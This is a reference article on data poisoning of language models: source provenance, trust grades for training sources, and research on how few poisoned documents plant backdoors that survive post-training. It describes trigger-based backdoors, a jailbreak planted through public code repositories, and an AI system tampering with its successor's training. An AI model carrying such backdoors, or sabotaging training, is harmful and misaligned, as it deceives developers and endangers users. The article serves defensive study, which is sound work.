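# Provenance and Baseline Trust Levels for AI Training Data

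## Where training data comes from and what poisoning is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. A training procedure derives the rules for these predictions from examples, instead of a programmer writing them. The largest models train on trillions of words from web pages, books, program code, conversations, and text produced by other models. Anyone who can add to or edit this training data has some chance of changing what the model does.

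Many kinds of people can add to or change training data. A stranger can leave a comment under a news article that a developer later copies. A chatbot user can rate its answers, a hired annotator can write sample answers, and one of the developer's engineers may be able to edit the files directly. Following the data through the making of a model shows where each of them can affect it.

### From web page to finished model

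Most training text comes from the web. Programs called crawlers visit web pages and save copies. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes such copies for anyone to use, and the large developers also run their own crawlers. Commercial developers seldom describe in detail what they do with the pages next. The steps are public for Dolma 3, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) retraced them in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

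A saved web page is mostly code for layout, menus and scripts. Text extraction removes this code and keeps the plain text. It also removes much of the markup that separated an article from the readers' comments below it, so the site owner's words and the visitors' words can end up in one undivided document.

Next, simple filtering rules drop pages from blocked addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages that repeat themselves or contain too many symbols. A language classifier then keeps documents that it gives a probability above 0.65 of being English. Another classifier scores each document for quality and keeps it if the score passes a threshold set for its topic. Another step removes duplicates. None of these steps checks who wrote the text or whether it is true. Graf and colleagues simulated replacing genuine comments on crawled pages with planted ones, and found that the swap made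 no significant difference to extraction and quality filtering.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, uses what is left. The model receives the text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, billions in a large model) to make the token that actually followed more probable. The procedure minimises the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. This sum doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if a false claim recurs in the data, training makes the model more likely to repeat it, just as it would with a true one.

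A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or decline harmful requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model on requests paired with good replies, both written by people or other models. Next they collect preference data, for which someone compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer uses many such judgements to adjust the model towards the kind of answer that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using this method to train models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they reply, trying different strategies and recognising their own mistakes.

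Post-training needs far less data than pretraining. Most pretraining data comes from the web, while most post-training data comes from annotators, users, staff and other models. Some of these contributors only make judgements, such as which of two answers is better, and so add to the training data without writing any text.

### What developers disclose about their sources

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. These cards cover training data only briefly. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process but doesn't list the datasets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a little more specific. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by models). Anthropic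 adds that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

EU law requires a second, fuller kind of document. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on an official template, as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains. The entries below come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Neither company specifies which sources it uses at which stage, so the last column reflects common practice in the field.

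| Source | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Stage it mostly feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl; text, image, code and speech sets from public repositories | Common Crawl; specialised sets from the platforms GitHub and Hugging Face | Pretraining |
| The developer's own crawl | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 | Pretraining |
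| Licensed and private data | Partners' archives and metadata; private datasets from third parties | Licensed text and images; private datasets from third parties | Both |
| Users | Interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Feedback and bug reports; chats and coding sessions that users allow | Post-training |
| Paid contributors | Vendors and experienced professionals | None listed | Post-training |
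| Staff | Data that OpenAI itself creates | Employees' use of internal-only models | Post-training |
| Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and of specialised internal and third-party models | Output of language, speech-to-text and vision-language models, some of them unreleased | Both |
| Print | None listed | Acquired physical texts | Pretraining |

No single document lists every source of Claude Opus 5's training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the same short source list as the September card. It omits users' chats, staff use and printed texts, all of which appear in the model's European summary. The summary leaves out the hired workers whom the card describes. A reader needs both documents to find out who could have contributed to the data.

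Even these summaries give only a coarse picture. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades them from A+ to F. The Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's C and D+. The Lab found 80 summaries in all, and none for another 46 models that, by its preliminary analysis, need one. Its *Claude Opus 5* evaluation notes that Anthropic describes no individual dataset besides Common Crawl. The summaries are of limited use for studying poisoning partly because the law is meant to help people exercise their rights, above all in copyright and data protection. Both companies therefore explain at some length how their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file that states what a website's operator allows crawlers to collect but gives no evidence of who wrote the site's content.

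The companies also do not publish what share of the data each source supplies. For Dolma 3, an open corpus, Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl accounts for 97% of documents and Wikipedia for 0.067%, or about one document in 1,500. Shares of text could look different, since documents vary in length, and the figures cannot be applied to GPT-6 Astra or Claude, whose mixtures are secret. The same researchers count two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, as drawn entirely from Common Crawl. Common Crawl appears as a single entry in source lists, but it contains the work of a vast number of separate writers.

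### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning is adding items to training data in order to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a customer-service model might answer normally in every test its developer runs, but reply with gibberish when a message contains the phrase "copper lantern". This happens because somebody planted documents in the training data in which gibberish follows that phrase. Training raises the probability of whatever comes next in the data, so the model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase. The phrase is called the trigger, and the behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is called a backdoor.

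Each planted document also has a provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who wrote it, and what happened to it before training. For a forum post, that would include the web address, the account that posted it, the crawl date, and any filtering or rewriting. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists auditable provenance records among the defences against poisoning, alongside filters for poisoned content.

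They also cite a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Pliny controlled only pages that anyone can post to. The source for this case is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it has less weight than a controlled experiment.

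Poisoning is deliberate, but a model can also behave oddly without an attacker's involvement. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a multi-year programme at the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes "natural" trojans, which are false shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut without having planted anything, in which case even perfect records of the data's origin would not identify a culprit.

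Attackers can have different aims in poisoning training data, and whether a developer's ordinary tests would catch the poisoning depends largely on the aim. The crudest aim is to make the model worse, for example by making it reason less well or waste computing power. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage. Performance tests are fairly good at catching it because it lowers the performance they measure. Banerjee and Aarne consider such attacks unlikely at present levels of capability, but they expect the incentive to grow as AI becomes central to weapons development.

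Another aim of poisoning is to bias what the model claims. Graf and colleagues tested this by pretraining small models on web text with a small amount of added material favouring one company over a rival (one pair was Boeing and Airbus). The models then gave a higher probability to statements in favour of the chosen company. Post-training on clean data weakened the preference but did not remove it. Banerjee and Aarne regard systematic political bias as the least worrying way an attacker could use a model, because standard evaluations would reveal it fairly easily. That seems right for a broad political slant, but it is less convincing for a preference between two aircraft makers, which a developer would find only if they thought to look for it.

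The remaining aim is to plant a hidden behaviour, and the standard method is a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model that produces insecure code when its input contains a trigger phrase. Reese and colleagues describe the behaviour as dormant until the trigger appears. Ordinary tests are therefore of little help, because a tester who does not know the trigger has an enormous number of possible inputs to try. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a more speculative possibility, the "secret loyalty", in which a model works for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judged that existing models were not yet capable enough for this.

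Real attacks may not fit under a single aim. Graf and colleagues classify a model that returns nonsense in response to certain phrases as degraded. But those phrases also work as triggers, and a general performance test could miss the fault as it would miss any other backdoor.

### Too much data to read

There is too much training data for anyone to guard against poisoning by reading it all and removing whatever looks wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic each put their text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading without a break would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens.

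Reading a sample does not help much either. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors in their experiments. A reviewer who reads n documents at random has a probability of about 1 − e^(−0.00000025n) of reading at least one poisoned document. For 100,000 documents, that is 2.5%. To have a 50% chance, the reviewer would have to read roughly 2.8 million documents, which would take about 23 years of full-time work at a minute each, and would still have to recognise the poisoned document. Banerjee and Aarne point out that sampling gets less effective as datasets grow.

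Repairing a finished model is a poor substitute for preventing the poisoning. The IARPA programme concentrated on inspecting finished models, and Reese and colleagues conclude that the problem of removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains unsolved. Repairs can reduce the threat, but the defender cannot be certain that the model is clean. Reese and colleagues also consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside datasets and models that AI development relies on.

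A developer has to decide how far to trust a source before seeing its items, based on who can write to the source and what checks are applied to their writing before training. The confidence a source deserves on those facts alone is its baseline trust level.

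## Grading a source by who can influence it

A source's baseline trust level reflects how hard it would be for an adversary to get chosen content into training through that source. The level applies to the source as a whole. A developer who reads one forum post and finds nothing wrong may trust that post a little more, but the forum's level stays the same because anyone could write the next post. Ranking sources by this level gives each one a source grade.

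Six questions are enough to place most sources:

1. Who may write to the source?
2. Which part of a training example do they control: the whole text, a fragment, the prompt, or only a rating?
3. Can they know, or choose, that a developer will train on what they write?
4. Can the content change after someone has inspected it?
5. What checks come between the writing and the training?
6. Can the developer identify the author and hold them to account?

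### Why the answers matter

People other than a source's intended contributors can also alter its contents. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists several points where an attacker can alter data: at the supplier, in transit, in storage, and in a running product whose records feed back into training. For example, fake accounts can post positive reviews so that a recommendation system promotes a product. A newspaper archive therefore has at least three groups of possible writers: the journalists, the supplier's technicians, and anyone who breaks into the newspaper's or supplier's systems.

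Writers also differ in how much of a training example they control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) uses the term "label limit" for a restriction on the attacker's control over labels, the answers that a model should learn to give. For example, an attacker might supply a photograph while someone else decides whether to label it "cat" or "dog". Chatbot users likewise control only part of an example. A user who types a prompt supplies the input, and a model supplies the reply. A user who clicks a thumbs-up supplies only a verdict on text that the model wrote.

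An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web cannot be sure that it will reach a model. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of poisoning "spray and pray", because the attacker does not control whether the text survives filtering or whether the developer selects it. Researchers have measured the chance that text is included, called the inclusion probability, for some kinds of web text. A contractor hired to write training data does not face this uncertainty. An employee may even be able to read the filtering code and write items that pass it.

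Inspecting a dataset is of little use if its content can change afterwards. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content at the old addresses. The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does. The publisher releases the hashes, and the developer compares them with hashes of the downloaded files. A match shows that the file is the one the publisher hashed, but it doesn't reveal whether the file was already poisoned.

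The value of a filter depends on how fast the attacker can produce documents. Suppose 250 poisoned documents must reach the training set and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned items. The attacker must then submit about 250,000 documents. Banerjee and Aarne, who use this example, put the total at 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion. Someone who generates web pages automatically could produce that many documents. A contractor who writes twenty answers a day, every day, would need 34 years. The calculation also overstates the filter's value, because it assumes the filter never discards good documents.

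Accountability works mainly by deterrence, so its value depends on the attacker. An employee who poisons data risks prosecution and a civil suit, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no legal test of how US computer-misuse law would apply to someone who used legitimate access. A foreign intelligence service mostly risks diplomatic trouble. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about executives, because senior people can often override security controls and may influence the reviews meant to catch them.

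### Nine sources compared

The table below is this reference's own synthesis, and its grades are judgements, not measurements. NIST, OWASP, and Banerjee and Aarne do not assign numbered tiers to sources of training data. Banerjee and Aarne write that AI integrity has no framework that "defines security levels", whereas the think tank RAND has published a framework for defending models against theft.

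Each grade starts from who can write to the source, because if anyone can write to it, so can any adversary. The answers to the other questions raise or lower the grade. The table lists when some sources' content becomes fixed, but people with access to the developer's storage could still alter it after that point.

| Source | Who may write | Part they control | Can they know or choose that it will enter training? | Can it change after inspection? | Checks before use | Is the author accountable? | Grade |
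|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web comment | Anyone | A fragment of a page | They can guess | Yes, until a crawler copies the page | Site moderation, automatic filters | No | Lowest |
| Public code repository | Anyone can open one; the owner decides what goes in | Whole files | They can guess | Yes, until the developer copies it | Automatic filters; maintainers' review in some projects | Usually just an account name | Lowest |
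| Wikipedia article | Almost anyone | A passage, sometimes the whole article | They can be fairly confident | Yes, until the developer copies it | Volunteer editors, automatic filters | Usually just an account name | Low |
| User's prompt | Any account holder | The request; a model writes the reply | They may know that the developer trains on chats, but not on which | No, once the developer logs it | Automatic filters and selection | Partly, through the account | Low |
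| User's rating | Any account holder | Only the judgement | They may know that the developer uses ratings, but not which | No, once the developer logs it | Comparison with other ratings, if the developer makes one | Partly, through the account | Low |
| Licensed archive, such as a newspaper's | The publisher's writers and the supplier's staff | Whole documents | The supplier knows; the writers often do not | Yes, until delivery | Editing, vetting of the supplier | Yes, under a contract | Middle |
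| Contractor's example answer | Hired workers | The whole answer | They know | Yes, until delivery | Review by the vendor or developer | Yes, often through the vendor | Middle |
| Staff-written data | Employees | The whole example | They know, and some can choose | Yes, if the author can edit the stored file | Internal review | Yes, as employees | High |
| Model-written data | Whoever shaped the model, its instructions or its source texts | The whole text, indirectly | The developer chooses | No, once the developer stores it | Automatic filters, often other models | Only the people behind the model | No higher than the model or its inputs |

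Staff-written data has the highest grade because so few people can write it, but those few are unusually well placed to do damage because they control whole examples and know where the data will go. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web text, because they expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own insiders. A high grade means that an adversary has few opportunities, but it doesn't measure how much damage one successful attempt would do.

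Some sources should have a separate grade for each part. Nobody wrote a newspaper article in 1995 to influence a language model, so the only worry about the older part of a newspaper archive is that someone altered the files later. That part could reasonably have a higher grade than last year's articles. A web page with comments should have one grade for the site owner's text and another for the visitors' comments. A developer can apply both grades only if text extraction keeps the comments separate.

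### Quality, truth and licence

A high baseline trust level means that a source is hard to poison. People sometimes call a source "trusted" because it is well written, accurate or legally safe to use, but a source can have any of these properties and still be easy to poison.

If an unknown account publishes a code library with tidy formatting, full documentation, working tests and one insecure default setting, a quality filter will probably keep it, because the code is good by most measures. The filter even helps the attacker by removing much of the sloppy code that could have taken the library's place in the corpus. OWASP warns that standard data quality checks are not sufficient against malicious changes, although they catch some.

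OWASP treats false facts as a security problem if someone planted them, and as a real risk outside security if they got in by accident. But data can also be poisoned without containing anything false. Suppose a manufacturer's staff post thousands of accurate reports about faults in a rival's products and none about faults in their own. This is data poisoning because its purpose is to change what a model later recommends. Each post would pass a fact-check, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the distortion, which comes entirely from the selection.

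A licence gives a developer permission to use data but doesn't change who wrote it. If an online forum sells its archive to an AI company, the company can sue the forum for breach of contract, but the posts still came from anonymous account holders. The archive should get about the same grade as forum posts scraped from the web, perhaps slightly better because the copy stops changing on delivery. OWASP suggests contract terms that cover provenance and liability. Such terms may make a supplier more careful, but a forum that never identified its users cannot truthfully guarantee who they are.

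### How published schemes divide the problem

NIST's taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast): control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, control of source code, query access, and label limit. It lists four for generative AI: control of training data, query access, control of the model, and control of resources, such as web pages that the model reads while it is running.

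"Training data control" means inserting or modifying some of the training samples. An anonymous commenter and an engineer with write access to the files can both do that, so the category does not help to rank them. NIST separately grades the attacker's knowledge, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, which partly distinguishes an employee who has studied the filters from a stranger who has not.

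The list for generative AI fits user data poorly. It omits label limit, even though preference data consists of labels and many of the people who supply it control only those labels. It also separates query access from control of training data, but a chatbot user who starts with only query access gains some control over training data if the developer trains on the conversation.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers the risk ranked fourth in a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. It places the highest risk in external data sources, which may contain unverified or malicious content, and recommends tracking where data came from and vetting vendors rigorously. It does not grade sources against each other. Poisoning is fifth in the edition that OWASP (2026) released on 3 August, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks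 for LLM applications*.

OWASP's guide to development-time threats is more useful for grading. It recommends keeping data in separate areas with restricted access, such as areas for external data, data engineering, training, and data collected in operation. It also lists what to look at in a supplier, including reputation, security practices, access controls and willingness to cooperate with audits. OWASP counts a company's own departments among its suppliers, so internal data is scrutinized too. The guide does not give a rule for turning these observations into a ranking.

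Banerjee and Aarne come closest to a ranking. In their summary diagram, poisoning post-training data requires internal access to the AI company, but poisoning pretraining data does not. This split is a sensible rough guide because most post-training data comes from private sources. It also explains why they expect insiders to succeed more often, since an insider can examine the filters first.

User feedback does not fit the split, as they concede in a footnote. They call data from users "semi-public" and describe an attacker who draws undesirable answers out of a chatbot and then rates them highly. Such an attacker needs an account but no access to the developer's systems, yet the ratings go into post-training. The attacker also supplies both the prompt and the rating, and so has more control than either row of the table suggests. Contractors also fit badly, because they are paid to write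 post-training data, but many work through an outside platform and may never have access to the developer's systems.

The split fails in these cases because it ties the training stage to the attacker's access, and the two can vary independently. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional attack in which Chinese operatives steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, study its data filters, and then flood public code repositories with poisoned text that will pass them. The operatives use inside knowledge to poison the data from outside the company. Asking separately who can write to a source and what they know about how data is selected covers such an attack.

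### Who would bother

A source is only as exclusive as the easiest way to write to it, and how easy that is depends on the adversary. Banerjee and Aarne describe four kinds of adversary. They consider nation-states the most likely to attack, and these have the money and skill to break into networks, recruit insiders or compromise suppliers. Insiders, whom they rate as moderately likely to attack, already have access. Terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, but they have fewer resources and would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public datasets. The fourth is an AI system with goals of its own, which might tamper with the training of its successor.

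A terrorist group may be unable to influence staff-written data, but a state that can place or recruit an employee could. The data's high grade therefore means less against such a state.

They leave out criminals and others who want money, arguing that stealing a model or demanding a ransom pays better. This seems too hasty for sources at the bottom of the table, where an attempt takes almost no resources. A company that wants chatbots to favour its product has a financial motive and needs only to publish web pages. Pliny the Liberator, the lone researcher behind the DeepSeek R1 case, doesn't fit their list either. If anyone can write to a source, it is safer to grade it without guessing who would want to influence it.

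### Biba's levels and the way up

Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, set out a formal model of this problem for computer security in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Earlier military work had concentrated on keeping information from people without clearance, but Biba was concerned with unreliable data corrupting reliable data. In his model, every user, program and piece of data has an integrity level, ranked from low to high. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. For example, a high-integrity payroll program could not read a low-integrity file that any visitor can edit.

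Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its level then falls to the lowest level it has read, and it can no longer write to anything higher. Carried over to a mixture of data whose parts have levels L₁, …, Lₙ, the rule is:

L(mixture) = min(L₁, …, Lₙ)

So a news article merged with its readers' comments has the level of the comments.

A model is trained on its whole corpus, so it would take the level of its least trusted source. A single anonymous comment among 10 trillion tokens would put it at the lowest level. Post-training on examples written by staff would not help, because the minimum of "lowest" and "high" is "lowest". Every web-trained model would therefore get the lowest level, even one used as a filter. So would everything these models write, including training data for later models.

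A scale that gives every model the same level is no use for comparing them. A developer who removes all comments and checks every vendor would get the same level as one who trains on the raw crawl. Averaging would be worse, because the 250 documents that can be enough for a backdoor would barely lower the average trust level of a billion documents. Biba's rule is right that good data does not clean bad data, but it doesn't account for the amount of bad data, so one poisoned document counts as much as a million.

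The low-water mark only moves down. An item from a low-trust source can become more trusted through endorsement, which is a deliberate check. David Clark and David Wilson included such a step in the security model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Outside data enters a business system through a certified procedure, which either turns it into trusted data or rejects it.

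For training data, the check might be an expert who approves the exact wording of an answer, or a program that verifies a mathematical proof. A check raises trust only in what it tests. Code that passes its tests does what the tests cover, but it may still contain a trigger. The checker also has to be more trustworthy than the source, and an automatic filter may not be. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could make a filter less accurate by poisoning its training data.

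An endorsement also lapses if someone can edit the item afterwards. OWASP notes that adding noise to training data to stop triggers from working does nothing against an attacker who can reach the data after that step. It recommends a separate training environment, where the developer can check everything that comes in from suppliers or from less protected parts of the company. Logs and signatures can then help show whether an item has changed since it was checked.

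Some poisoned data may contain nothing that a check could detect. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the attack worked. They also cite backdoors that a model acquires by generalising, where neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour appears in the training data. Carefully reading each such item is a weak basis for endorsing it, so the developer has to rely on what it knows about who could have written it.

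## How many poisoned examples it takes

A source's grade reflects how easily an adversary can write to it, but the danger also depends on how much the adversary has to write. The dose is the number of poisoned items in the final training set, or their share of it. A contractor could easily write 100 poisoned examples but not 100,000, yet has the same grade either way. The dose an attack needs also differs between pretraining and the parts of post-training, so a developer has to consider which stage each source feeds.

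Studies of pretraining used to report the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. If an attack needed a fixed share, large models would be safer than small ones because they train on more data. For example, 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 10 billion tokens, and an adversary would struggle to get that much text into the corpus.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that is a standard estimate of how much data suits a model of a given size. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as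 the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was the one in the "copper lantern" example, gibberish after a trigger. The researchers detected it by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens:

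perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens))

The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts and treated a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a sign of success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so the number needed could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. But if success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

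In most of these runs, larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a diluting effect of the extra text. Other experiments in the same work make that unlikely. In one, the researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates.

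The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. When the attack trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

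In the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. With natural logarithms, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises log log n by only about a quarter. They caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains. A higher learning rate makes each example change the model more, and in one set of GPT-3.5 runs it cut the required number from 90 to 20. Each poisoned example had less effect when packed densely into a few batches than when spread thinly. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, a long run of clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one behaviour under one training recipe,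 and a developer should not assume that a smaller number is safe.

### Adding clean data does not dilute the poison

If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, a 10-trillion-token corpus would take about six million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the number needed is the same for a corpus of any size, it would take 250. Adding trusted text lowers the poisoned share but doesn't change the number of poisoned documents.

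A low-trust source can therefore be dangerous even if it supplies very little of the corpus. If Wikipedia made up the same share of a billion-document corpus as it does of Dolma 3, it would supply about 670,000 documents, and an adversary would need to control about one in 2,700 of them. A larger corpus probably also contains more pages that strangers can edit, which gives the adversary more chances to insert the same number of poisoned documents.

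*SilentCall* (2026), a replication, supports counting poisoned examples, although its number is higher. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, that planted a hidden tool call (an instruction from the model to another program). A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning, so this is a narrower test of dilution. The runs also showed an upper limit for the attacker, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour no longer depended on the trigger and was easy to catch.

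The gap between 50 to 90 examples and about 1,000 could come from the behaviour, the model or the training settings. More complex triggers also seem to need more examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested progressively more complex triggers, starting from a single token. At the most complex setting, in most runs the model had not learned the backdoor within 10,000 examples.

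### Whether the poison survives post-training

Souly and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. They also did not put their pretrained gibberish models through realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study's result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of leaking data.

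In a small test, they further trained the models that switched to German, using German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples were enough to weaken the backdoor substantially, and at least 100 brought its success rate below 30%. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer could not do as well without knowing what the attacker had planted.

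Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already followed poison from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean example answers and preference data. Three of the four planted behaviours survived:

- gibberish after a trigger
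- repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger
- a bias towards one product or false fact over another, without any trigger

The fourth was a backdoor for harmful requests, and ordinary safety training overwrote it. The trigger still changed the output, but mostly into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only for the gibberish attack, which survived at 0.001% of the training data (1 million of 100 billion tokens) but not clearly at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) succeeded. Both of these doses fall between Zhang and colleagues' two, so the results are compatible, even though Zhang and colleagues reported a percentage. They could not have tested whether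 the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered, because all their models trained on the same amount of text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The attacker controlled at most 0.1% of the pretraining text and aimed to make the agents run a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program. Post-training was clean and included example answers, preference data and reinforcement learning.

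Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt contained the command. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5% for the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

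This shows that post-training does not reliably remove poison, even when the planted behaviour is an action, but not that 250 documents are enough to plant such a behaviour. When the researchers lowered the dose for the rare-string trigger, with a single run at each level, success fell from 20.0% at a dose of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, to 1.4% at 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents were short, about 500,000 tokens in total. Souly and colleagues used roughly the same amount of poisoned text to make models produce gibberish, with far more success.

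How the attacker writes the documents also matters. At the full 0.1% dose with the file-path trigger, poisoned documents in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% success rate, while imitation chat transcripts produced 3.2%. A dose measured with one kind of document can therefore be much higher than a more skilful attacker would need. Hu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results do not test whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Hu and colleagues also credit Souly and colleagues with showing that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not show this.

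### Example answers and the effect of model size

Instruction tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, trains a model on example answers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned about 100 of roughly 5,000 examples so that a model would judge any text mentioning "James Bond" to be positive. When the poisoned examples had false labels, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, on tasks outside its training data. With correct labels the rate was 55.6%, rising to 77.6% with 400 correctly labeled poisoned examples. Checking labels would therefore have weakened the attack but not stopped it.

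These models trained on the data ten times, so each poisoned example had ten chances to take effect. The rate was 21.4% after two passes and 92.8% after ten. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass, so the raw counts are hard to compare.

The number of tasks the poisoned examples covered also mattered. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues used 756 poisoned examples to make a model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The examples lowered its scores by 43 to 46 points when spread over 36 tasks, but by only 10.6 points when concentrated in two. An unpoisoned model lost nearly as much, 8.1 points, when the trigger was inserted.

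The same work gives mixed evidence on how model size affects vulnerability. In the "James Bond" experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model had more than double the error rate of a 770-million-parameter model. When the attack aimed to cause failure at any task, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the most resistant.

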